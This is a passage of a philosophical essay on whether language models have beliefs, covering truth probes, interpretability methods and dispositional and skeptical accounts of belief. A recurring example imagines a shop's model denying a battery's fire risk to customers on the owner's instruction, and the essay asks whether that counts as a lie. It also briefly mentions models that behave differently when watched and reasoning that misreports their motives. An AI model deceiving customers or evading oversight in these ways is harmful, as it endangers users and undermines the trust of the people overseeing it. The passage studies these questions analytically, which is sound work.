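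Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for an internal mark of truth. A model would have one if it tagged sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and used the tag to work out what to write. They set four conditions for a state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

To test accuracy, researchers decode the tag for statements whose truth is settled and which the model should have learned. The tag fails the test if it marks these no better than chance. The reasoning is that if a model has beliefs, their truth should help explain why it performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model deliberately trained on false text could have beliefs that are reasonable but very inaccurate. They chose accuracy because it is much easier to test.

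A candidate can also pass this test by tracking something other than truth. Researchers have to use uncontroversial statements, and the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online and widely believed. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used accuracy alone to build a probe that separated true from false statements well. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test data included sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is roughly chance. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not help, so the probes had not learned to detect truth in general.

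Coherence requires the tags to be logically consistent. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the tag for true, then so should "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the negation of either should get the tag for false. The tags must also be consistent for compound sentences, and rewording a sentence should not change its tag. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer will not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd.

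In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues had introduced a method based on consistency. It searches a model's activations for a pattern in which the values for a statement and its negation add up to roughly 1. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, failed when they rephrased sentences using negations. They also raised an objection that better data would not remove, which is that properties other than truth are consistent in the same way. One is being true in the Sherlock Holmes stories. If "Holmes lives in Baker Street" has this property, then "Holmes does not live in Baker Street" lacks it. The same holds, on many questions, for being believed by most Westerners. A search for consistency alone could find any of these properties, and nothing in the method would show which one it had found.

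Uniformity requires the same tag, decoded in the same way, on every subject. To test this, a researcher might train a probe on sentences about cities and apply it to sentences about plants or the sizes of numbers. If truth lies in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for plants, the tag is not uniform. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found something close to this even within a single subject, where the direction of truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

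Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and allow that a model could track truth piecemeal and still have beliefs in some sense. Better probes might find a consistent pattern where current ones find none. This suggests that uniformity is necessary for us to measure a model's beliefs, not for the model to have them. A representationalist who thinks beliefs are real states of the model should not say that the model acquires them when our probes improve.

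The fourth condition, use, requires the model to rely on the tag when it produces text. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether "Paris is in France" is true and altering the activations that seemed to encode truth. If this systematically makes the model's answers worse, the model was using those activations. The tag fails the condition if a probe decodes truth accurately but altering the activations doesn't change what the model writes.

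It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation as a belief than to test whether it uses one for grammar. If we change a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are", and there is little else to check. The effect of a belief, however, depends on what the believer is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both perform better with true beliefs, but they would write opposite things. Asking whether a sentence is true also tests only one use of a belief. A driver who thinks the bridge is closed will say so if asked, but will also take another route.

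### What later work has changed

Those criticisms apply to the first truth probes, and later work has answered some of them. Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark found a clear linear separation of true from false statements in sufficiently large models, and that this separation carried over from one set of statements to another. It also cites Bao and colleagues (2025) as evidence that researchers can overcome many of the problems with negation. Lennart Bürger and colleagues propose that models have two directions for truth, a general one that carries over to new topics and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. This would explain the failures with "Penguins cannot fly", because a probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot tell the two directions apart.

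Researchers no longer have to study one representation at a time. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced chains of intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They found that it combined separately stored facts to answer a question, and that when writing verse it activated candidate rhyme words before writing the line that led up to them. It also used the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and most language-specific processing came at the end. This last result is the most useful to representationalists, because a belief should be an attitude to a proposition, however the proposition is worded.

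Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These "activation oracles" have uncovered undesirable tendencies that developers had introduced by further training. Unlike a probe, an oracle doesn't require the researcher to choose a property and collect labelled examples of it beforehand. But its answer is itself the output of a language model, so someone still has to check it.

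None of this establishes that a model has a single way of marking sentences as true that guides what it writes in general. Goldstein and Levinstein say they have no full answer to whether models tag sentences this way, and Friedman and Duede find no consensus on whether models have beliefs.

### Does the state aim at truth?

Hofweber and colleagues think that a model could represent the world well and still lack something needed for belief. Different mental states have different standards of correctness, and the standard for belief is truth. Someone who isn't a head chef can imagine being one without making a mistake, but believing it would be a mistake even if it made them more confident in the kitchen.

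Hofweber and colleagues then argue that a language model's internal states are supposed to help it predict text, since pretraining adjusts the model only to improve its predictions. The model may build a representation of the world because this helps it predict. But if a simpler, inaccurate representation predicted the text just as well, nothing would be wrong with the model for using it. The standard for its states is therefore success at prediction, and truth is at most a means to that. They conclude that a model with pretraining alone does not in general have beliefs. They add that it has no obligation to be consistent either, since the text it is supposed to model contradicts itself all the time.

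Other kinds of training might supply the missing standard. Hofweber and colleagues discuss three:

- **Human feedback.** If raters reward true answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth. One doubt is that the states may answer only to what the raters believe.
- **Perception.** A camera can make a model's states respond to the world as ours respond to what we see. Again, one could say that they answer only to how things look to the camera.
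- **Chosen text.** Developers could pretrain a model on text that they selected because it is true. The purpose matters here. A model whose training text merely happened to be true would not acquire the standard.

If an internal state can count as a belief because training selected it for tracking the truth, then the chatbots that most people use may well have beliefs, since they were trained on the judgments of human raters, who reward true answers. How strong the link to truth must be remains open. Raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, and a state that training selected because it predicts what a rater will like is not obviously a belief. Rewarding a model for solutions that a program can check, as in arithmetic, would avoid relying on raters' opinions, but only for questions that a program can settle.

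Herrmann and Levinstein give a reason to doubt that the training objective matters this much. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, not for truth, yet we track the truth on many matters because doing so helped them survive. They conclude that a system can track the truth without having truth as its goal. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this, but the comparison also raises a problem for their argument. A false belief was a mistake even if it helped our ancestors have children. If the human brain can acquire the standard of truth because tracking truth served some other end, Hofweber and colleagues need to explain why a network trained to predict text cannot. One might answer that human beliefs get their standard from learning, conversation and criticism, not from evolution. Posttraining, in which raters correct a model, would then seem the likely place for a model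 to get it too.

### Reading a model's attitudes off its insides

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a research programme that would make the representationalist's question practical. Its aim is "thought logging", a system that takes facts about a model's computation and lists the model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

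The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on, but Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked how one could work out from those facts his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Nobody will ever know that much about a person, but researchers do have nearly all the relevant facts about a model's computations.

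Chalmers argues that the log must contain whole propositions and the system's attitudes toward them. If researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, they can't tell from that alone whether it represents that it should kill humans or that it should not. And if the system represents an earthquake, it matters a great deal whether it believes that one has happened or wants one to happen.

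Existing methods provide parts of such a log. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) scrambled a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer output "Paris" as the tower's location, then restored activations until the answer came back. This pointed to a middle layer as important for recalling the fact. When researchers edit that layer to favour "Rome", the model will even generate advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But if prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it does not name the Eiffel Tower. This is quite different from a person changing her mind, though facts implanted by other methods can resemble genuine ones more closely inside the model.

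Sparse autoencoders are networks that break a model's activations down into many separate features, without anyone specifying the features in advance. In 2024 researchers extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But the method mainly finds concepts, and the log has to record propositions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues have begun to address this with a probe that detects which name goes with which country, and so can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. The probe works only in small artificial settings.

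Chalmers argues that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable log of the model's thoughts, because it often misreports why the model gave its answer and leaves much out. Current probes can't supply what is missing, because training them requires facts that the researcher already knows and because it is unclear how to extend them from beliefs to goals. Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades to develop.

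### Why behaviour still matters

Friedman and Duede doubt that this research can succeed if it starts from a model's internal states. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as true for some purpose. Both attitudes influence action, occur across many subjects and need some consistency, so a state could do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still not be a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by varying the situation, because a belief responds to evidence and otherwise stays the same, while acceptance changes with what is practically at stake. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences does not detect this difference.

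They also worry that researchers' choice of concepts shapes the results. In Othello-GPT, probes give very different results when researchers label the discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, instead of by color. The choice of concept is harder to check for truth, because "true" and "widely believed by experts" give the same label to most of the sentences a researcher would use.

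Friedman and Duede take their positive proposal from a debate in neuroscience. John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, and that studying feathers makes sense only once we know that birds fly by flapping their wings. Their more detailed example is a fish that finds things in the dark using an electric field. Researchers had tested it with signals that covered its whole body. They did not realise that prey produce small local signals until they watched it hunt, and tests with these signals revealed a filtering mechanism they had missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers to study models in the same spirit, by varying the instructions, the type of request, the available tools and how much of the conversation the models retain. They think this could answer many practical questions about trust and deployment without settling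 whether models have mental states.

The argument shows that a probe result on one list of sentences is weak evidence of belief. It doesn't show that looking inside the model is a mistake, and Friedman and Duede don't claim that it is. Researchers can run the same probe while they vary the situation, and Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use already ties the internal state to what the model does. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge that behavioural evidence has a weakness, because a model may act differently when it detects that someone is watching. If such a model behaved well in every situation the testers thought of, its internal states might be the only evidence left.

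### The battery case

A representationalist would examine the shop's model as it tells the customer that the battery cannot catch fire, to see whether it is in a state that represents the battery as a fire risk and has the role of a belief. If it is, the model is asserting what it believes to be false. A lie would involve this kind of mismatch between an internal state and an assertion, and in principle someone could find the mismatch by inspecting the model.

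Researchers would first need a truth probe that had passed Herrmann and Levinstein's tests on other subjects. They would then apply it to the statement that the battery can catch fire, both in the neutral conversation and under the owner's instruction. If the probe classifies the statement as true in both, the model's denial does not match its belief. If the classification changes under the instruction, the instruction may have changed the model's belief, and the denial would be an honest error. But the probe may instead be detecting what the current text presents as true, which would be hard to distinguish from what the model believes on ordinary test sentences.

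Editing the activations could help with this, and could also show whether the storage guide warned about heat because of the fire risk. Researchers could change the tag on the statement that the battery can catch fire and have the model write the guide again. If the warning disappears, the model was relying on its representation of the fire risk to produce it, even while working for the shop. If the warning stays, it probably came from somewhere else.

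This would bear on whether the model believed that its statement was false, but the traditional definition of lying also requires that the model intend the customer to believe the statement. To establish that intention, researchers would have to identify a goal inside the network, and it is unclear whether current probes can do this. Measuring the model's confidence from how likely it is to answer "yes" would not remove the need to inspect the network. Hofweber and colleagues, who propose such a measure, say that it would not work for a model that has learned to lie. In the shop, it would only record the model's denial.

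## Belief as a pattern of dispositions, and cases in between

Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is thin will say so if asked, skate warily, warn other skaters and shudder at the thought of falling in. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used this example in 1949 to suggest that believing the ice is thin is a matter of being prone to speak, act, imagine and feel in these ways. Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) developed the suggestion into a detailed theory.

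### Matching a stereotype

A disposition is what a thing would do, or would probably do, in given conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits in a cupboard. Personality traits are clusters of dispositions. A hot-tempered person tends to respond angrily to small provocations, cool off slowly after a fight and get frustrated quickly. Schwitzgebel calls the cluster we associate with a trait its dispositional stereotype, and argues that every belief has one too. On his account, to believe something is to match that belief's stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter.

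His main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of its dispositions are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. The rest are phenomenal, meaning dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised at finding no beer there. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief.

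People with a belief do not always act as its stereotype predicts. Joe knows that there is beer in his fridge but denies it to a thirsty guest because he is stingy. Schwitzgebel treats this as an excused deviation, which does not count against Joe's having the belief. Joe would still go to the fridge for a beer and be surprised to find none. If he denied having beer without any wish to mislead and without misunderstanding the question, we would conclude that he didn't realise it was there. No exact rule separates excused deviations from the others, but it helps to ask how far the deviation spreads. Excuses also need some limit, because otherwise we could defend any claim about what someone believes by excusing all the evidence against it.

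### The surface and what lies beneath

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel uses "superficialism" to name the view that surface facts alone settle what someone believes. Interpretationism is also superficialist, but it usually takes the surface to be behaviour. Schwitzgebel also includes conscious experiences and the tendency to pass from one thought to another, but not brain states or the low-level organisation of the mind.

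The difference shows up in a case from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who imagined creatures that think about the weather but are built so that they can never act on their thoughts. An interpretationist who relies on behaviour has no behaviour to interpret. For Schwitzgebel, the creatures can be believers because they have the right experiences and draw the right conclusions, and their inability to act excuses the missing behaviour. He also takes beliefs one at a time and asks how well a person fits the stereotype for each, whereas an interpretationist ascribes beliefs and desires together.

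Schwitzgebel uses an example to argue that a creature's inner workings don't matter to whether it has a belief. He imagines an alien that recoils in horror at an online advertisement for plaid dungarees. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous, even if its mind works as differently from ours as possible. We would not say this of a creature that had a brain like ours but none of these reactions.

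Schwitzgebel also has a practical argument. Suppose we kept the word "belief" for creatures with our inner workings and used "schmelief" for those that act, think and feel as we do but work differently inside. We would soon want a third word for what the two groups have in common, because we mostly ask what a friend thinks in order to know how she will act and feel. He expects this third word to be the useful one, and he thinks "belief" should have had its meaning all along.

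A superficialist therefore can't deny beliefs to the machine with a stored reply for every hour-long conversation merely because of how it works. She has to point to dispositions it lacks. For example, it can't carry on sensibly after the hour is up, and it presumably feels nothing.

### Between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes a driver, Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he will have to take another route. The next morning he drives towards the bridge and remembers the email only when he sees that the bridge is closed. The day after, he does the same thing. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and he asks his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes past the shop.

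It is unclear whether Ben believes that the bridge is closed. He isn't merely unsure, because he would say with complete conviction that it is closed if anyone asked. If his belief comes and goes, it is hard to say what he believes when he is asleep or thinking about something else. If he believes both that the bridge is closed and that it is open, we would have to explain in which respects he believes each, and Schwitzgebel thinks that explanation would tell us everything we wanted to know.

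Schwitzgebel himself says that Ben is between believing and not believing. He holds that once we have described all of Ben's dispositions, there is no further fact about whether Ben believes the bridge is closed. A short answer may still be enough for a particular purpose. We can tell a colleague who wonders whether Ben has heard the news that he knows the bridge is closed, but the same answer would mislead a manager who wonders whether he will be on time tomorrow.

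### Which dispositions a language model has

A language model has behavioural dispositions, though if it produces only text, these are all dispositions to write. It also has something like cognitive dispositions. For example, a model that gives Paris as the capital of France will suggest other cities to a tourist who wants to avoid the capital. Whether it has phenomenal dispositions depends on whether it is conscious. Schwitzgebel reports that scientific and popular opinion strongly favours the view that no AI system is yet conscious in a meaningful way. He expects that consensus to break down, perhaps soon, and doesn't expect a new one for a long time, because every test for consciousness relies on assumptions that opponents can reasonably reject.

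If models feel nothing, they are at best in-between believers on his account, even about the capital of France. But we will still want to talk about how they are likely to respond, so he proposes a second concept, which he writes as "belief" with an asterisk. It keeps the behavioural dispositions, and the cognitive ones that we can describe in terms of behaviour, and drops the felt ones. Roughly, a model has this starred belief that P if:

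- it consistently says P when someone asks it directly
- it frequently writes P, or something consistent with P, when P is relevant to what it is writing
- it rarely denies P, claims not to know whether P, or denies something that plainly follows from P
- when P and its other starred beliefs plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly writes Q or enters a state that makes writing Q easier
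- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, said that iron has atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that the model had no starred belief about this, though he thought models came close enough for widely known facts. Models have improved a great deal since, so the example is better as an illustration of the conditions than as evidence about current systems. The conditions also leave room for in-between cases, such as a model that uses an implanted fact in one task and rejects it in another. Schwitzgebel recommends asking only whether ascribing the belief is good enough for the purpose at hand.

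### Why usage may settle it

Schwitzgebel thinks that people will come to say without hesitation that machines have beliefs, and that robots will make this hard to avoid. For example, a nursing robot might leave a patient's pills in a drawer, and someone might move them while it is away. If the robot goes to the drawer at pill time, finds it empty and asks whether somebody has moved the pills, the natural explanation is that it thought they were there. He expects that even people convinced that the robot feels nothing will tire of qualifying such statements, and that the loose sense of "belief" will eventually become its literal meaning.

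This would be a change in the meaning of "belief", not a discovery about robots. Schwitzgebel says that robots would still be only in-between believers in the current sense, and that people who care about consciousness would need other words to argue about it. During the transition, the change could cause the confusion DeVita fears. But it makes the dispute partly a question of which concept we want, which a new experiment on a model could not settle by itself.

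### Leaving feelings out

Other dispositionalists leave feelings out of their accounts of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call this view narrow dispositionalism and Schwitzgebel's view, which includes them, wide dispositionalism. Stalnaker's paired definitions of belief and desire are narrow because they mention only what someone tends to do.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the dispositional account to language agents, systems that add memory and planning to a language model. Park and colleagues (2023) created a simulated town of such agents, called Smallville. The software records each agent's observations and plans as sentences and feeds the important ones back to the model, which plans the agent's next day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, met every resident to invite them and ask what activities they would like, then worked their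 suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidates for its beliefs are the sentences in its memory, because it is disposed to speak, plan and act on them. They conclude that, on any viable narrow account, language agents have beliefs and desires.

They doubt that feelings should be part of an account of belief, because if advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious. They add that, as far as they know, Schwitzgebel has never argued that the wide account explains more than the narrow one.

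In his paper on superficialism, Schwitzgebel argues for including feelings because we care about them when we ask what people believe. We want to know what a friend silently thinks of a new boyfriend's clothes as well as what she will say. He adds that if someone condemned plaid dungarees but secretly felt delight whenever she saw them, we would hesitate to say that she believed they were hideous.

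But this example is about feelings that conflict with behaviour, and a model that feels nothing has no secret delight to contradict what it does. Schwitzgebel accepts that people probably have different intuitions about beings that behave just like us but have no experience, and he does not strongly object to defending a behaviour-only account on practical grounds. His starred belief and the narrow dispositionalist's belief are much the same for predicting what a model will write.

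### What produces the pattern

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that beliefs have no stereotypes, because what a belief leads a person to do always depends on their other states of mind. Socrates, for example, believed that his cup contained hemlock and drank it. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any typical effects beyond a right answer in a quiz. The belief that there is beer in the fridge seems to have a stereotype only because so many people want similar things. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are stored information and that dispositions are among their effects. They compare defining a belief by its dispositions to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes.

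Schwitzgebel does not try to define belief without mentioning other beliefs and desires, so he can allow that someone resolved to die is disposed to drink what she believes is poison. He also thinks that we can extend a stereotype to new situations. If someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous put on a pair to repel a suitor, this would count towards her having the belief. But we seem to work out such cases from the content of the belief and the person's wishes, which is how Moore and Botterill think beliefs produce action. Their point about Napoleon matters for language models too, because much of what a model appears to believe is of this kind. If the stereotype amounts to little more than giving the right answer, a model can easily match it.

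The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum go further and hold that a scientific theory of belief must describe the mental machinery behind the dispositions. An old experiment with playing cards shows the appeal of this view. People asked to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer errors than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, though these are the same cards. The difference makes sense if the two groups represent the task differently, but a list of their dispositions would only record the difference without explaining it.

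Schwitzgebel replies that psychologists can study extraversion scientifically without defining it by its basis in the brain. The details of human mechanisms belong to the science of humans, and a general account of belief should also cover aliens and machines. This is a good reason not to require human mechanisms for belief, but it does not rule out representationalism, which can require an internal state with the right role without requiring that it work as ours do.

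In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel also objects that representationalism needs to specify which representation causes a given action. When Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, the cause might be a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer on the bottom shelf of the fridge door, or that there is probably beer where her roommate usually puts it. Nobody can currently tell which. In a language model, researchers could at least alter the candidate representations one at a time and see what changes. In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if we could someday identify the structure that amounts to believing, say, that one's daughter is at school.

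Cases like Ben's do less to settle the dispute than they first seem to, because Moore and Botterill explain them by internal states. On their account, a man who can pick out an old friend's name from a list but can't recall it unaided has stored the name but can't easily access it. They take this distinction between storage and access from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. Someone who feels sure of a higher power in church but argues against one in a seminar has conflicting beliefs. Ben, groggy in the morning, fails to retrieve what he learned from the email, and either an old belief or mere habit guides his driving. Moore and Botterill object that "partial match" lumps these cases together, but they don't insist on a yes-or-no answer about what Ben believes.

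Schwitzgebel grants that representationalists can accept in-between cases, since an internal state may play only part of the role of a belief. He also distinguishes several kinds of partial match, including partial forgetting and self-deception, and welcomes research into their causes. The remaining disagreement is about whether those causes are part of what Ben believes or only explain it. Either way, someone who wants to correct a model needs to know the causes. A model that has stored a fact but can't retrieve it under some wordings needs a different repair from one that has stored two conflicting versions, even if both give equally mixed answers.

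### The battery case

The owner's instruction may excuse the shop assistant's denial, as stinginess excuses Joe's, depending on how much of the model's behavior the instruction affects. If the model still treats the battery as a fire hazard in everything except its answers to customers, it matches the stereotype for believing that the battery can burn, as closely as a system without feelings can match it.

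Suppose instead that the instruction changes only some of the model's behavior. The model lists the battery as a hazard for the insurer, but it tells the staff that they need no extinguisher nearby, and its advice about charging the battery overnight depends on how they ask. The model is between believing and not believing that the battery can catch fire. A dispositionalist can describe what the model does in each circumstance, and she does not think this description leaves out what it really believes.

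If there is no yes-or-no answer about the belief, there may be none about whether the model lied, at least by the traditional definition. Schwitzgebel describes Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. It would be misleading to call her simply honest or dishonest, and more useful to say what we can trust her about. Similarly, we can ask how well the model's words to the customer match its whole pattern of dispositions. A flat statement that the battery cannot catch fire matches the mixed pattern badly, and a warning that there may be some risk would match it better. We should leave the model's other denials to customers out of the comparison, or it could look honest merely by repeating the denial.

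Feelings matter here too. A human assistant who repeats the owner's claim may silently think that it is false, and on the wide account that thought is part of her belief that it is false. A model might write the same words in its reasoning before it answers, but if it has no experiences, it lacks the felt part of the belief. On the wide account it then never fully believes that the battery can burn, so its denial can at most come close to being a lie. On the narrow account, a model that treats the battery as dangerous everywhere else can lie as fully as the human assistant, provided it also intends the customer to believe what it says.

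## Reasons to deny that language models believe anything

Interpretationists look at what a model does, representationalists examine its internal states, and dispositionalists ask how it would act, think and feel in many situations. All three need evidence about the particular model. Skeptics think that general facts about language models, such as what they learn from and how they produce text, already give us reason not to say that they have beliefs. Several of their arguments are primarily about meaning. If a model doesn't understand the sentence "Penguins cannot fly", the fact that it writes the sentence is no sign that it believes that penguins cannot fly.

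### The argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, separate the form of language from its meaning. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) Form is whatever we can observe, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning connects form to something outside language, above all to what the speaker is trying to get across, which they call her communicative intent. They write it as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs that match expressions in E with intents in I. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Their argument is:

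1. A language model learns from form alone.
2. Meaning connects form to something outside language.
3. Form alone does not give a learner enough to work out this connection.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller defend the third premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way, and A is satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus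 has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything, so it can't help. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, the same plea for help, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub could not learn what the programs mean if it never saw what any of them does with an input.

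Bender, Gebru and colleagues made a related argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together pieces of language according to how they combine in its training text, without reference to what they mean. They argue that its output has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. In their view, the text seems coherent to us because we are used to looking for a speaker's meaning and supply it ourselves, as A did for the octopus.

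The first premise is no longer true of most chatbots. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, but developers now also train chatbots on raters' judgments. Many models take in images, or run programs and read the results, which the Java model could not do. In *Deflating Deflationism*, the philosophers and AI researchers Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street point out that raters' feedback rewards a model for predicting what people will like, so the model could plausibly learn something about listeners' states of mind.

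The third premise matters even for a model that has seen only text. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that such a model has a numerical code for "rainbow" without having seen a rainbow. But it may come to represent the world because doing so helps it predict text, and they think the evidence from inside models shows that this happens. The Othello network, for example, recovered the state of a board from lists of moves. A skeptic can answer that it was the researchers who connected the pattern inside the network with a real board. The two sides still disagree about whether matching the world is enough to make a structure about the world, or whether the structure also needs some contact with the things it matches.

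Better performance weakens the story but doesn't settle this disagreement. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, yet today's chatbots give sensible answers about bears and sticks. Someone who replies that this test was not sensitive enough can't also treat GPT-2's silly answer as strong support for the argument.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a model has no beliefs. The octopus believes that certain signals tend to follow others, and that cutting the cable will let it take B's place, but it has no beliefs about coconuts or bears. So an opponent could accept every step and conclude only that a model's beliefs are about text.

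### The argument from use

Shanahan says that when we give a bare language model "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong", we have really asked which words are likely to come next in human writing. He compares this with "Twinkle twinkle", which the model continues with "little star", and with a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. To us, these are a fact about the world, a line from a nursery rhyme and a fact within a novel, but the model does the same thing each time. And knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle twinkle" can't be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, because "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a statement that anyone could know.

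He argues that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can tell truth from falsehood, which requires being able to revise what it holds in light of evidence from the world. A bare model can't do this, and neither can a simple chatbot, which consists of a bare model and a program that manages the turns of the conversation. So neither has beliefs in the full sense.

Shanahan imagines that Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says Burundi. She then asks a chatbot and gets the same answer. Bob could look at a map, ask somebody who knows the region or argue the point with Alice. He can believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda without doing any of this, but he has to be able to check things. Alice may say casually that the chatbot knew the answer too, much as people say that their phone thinks they are in the car park. But if she said that Wikipedia knew it, people would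 take this as a figure of speech.

Many readers took Shanahan to mean that a chatbot is just a next-word predictor and so can't have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever call this inference the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* linen and cotton and has no value. Millière and Buckner describe a similar "redescription fallacy", which mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does.

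These replies don't address what Shanahan says he meant. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) regrets some of his wording and explains that he was making a point about words, not metaphysics. When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He thinks the word originally applied to creatures that find things out and then act differently. If we ask a person whether a pot across the room is full of water, she can walk over, look in and tell us, but a simple chatbot can't.

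Shanahan sees less need for caution about attributing beliefs to systems as they become able to do more. He considers models that take in images, models that can fetch web pages or run code, and models that control a robot or a figure in a simulated world, but he doesn't think any one of these additions is enough. A model that says "dog" when shown a photograph may be responding to a kennel in the picture rather than to the dog. In the 2022 robot system SayCan, a language model suggested steps such as finding a sponge, while a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which steps were possible. The robot dealt with real spills, but it used language for far less than people do.

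On this scale, ascribing beliefs to today's coding agents requires far fewer caveats than ascribing them to the chatbots Shanahan first wrote about. A coding agent might expect its program to work, run the tests, read an error message and rewrite a function, which is a textual version of walking over to look in the pot. An agent that controls a camera could also take another look to tell the dog from the kennel.

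It also follows that the word "belief" may suit some of an agent's states better than others. It is more natural to say that an agent believes a test failed, which it learned by running the test, than that it believes Burundi is south of Rwanda, which it learned from text and has never checked. But Shanahan requires only that a believer be able to check, and an agent with a web browser could check the claim about Burundi too.

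The rest of Shanahan's argument doesn't depend on a model's lack of tools. People learn language by living among other speakers and doing things with them, while a model starts from a store of text. Shanahan thinks this difference matters when we decide how to talk about a system. But people do extend words beyond their original uses. They first said "fly" of birds, and now say it of aeroplanes without adding a caveat.

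### The argument from missing intentions

Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said is false. If her audience's most natural interpretation determined what she said, her statement would be true. So what she said depends at least partly on what she intended.

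Some argue that a string of sounds or letters could mean anything, and that only conventions give it a meaning. Conventions differ from place to place. In Britain, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car, while in Canada it is about footwear, so the speaker's intention is needed to settle which conventions she is following. On this view, a text has literal meaning only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions. They argue that language models can't plausibly have such intentions, so their outputs have no literal meaning and assert nothing.

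Few speakers ever think about conventions, and children speak well without knowing what a convention is, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions. These connect a speaker's internal representations with what she says. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. If her thought containing the animal concept led her to speak, she meant the animal.

They give several reasons why a model can't have even these:

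- The software that splits text into tokens goes by how often strings of letters occur, so many tokens are not units of meaning.
- It gives "bat" the same code whether the text is about animals or cricket.
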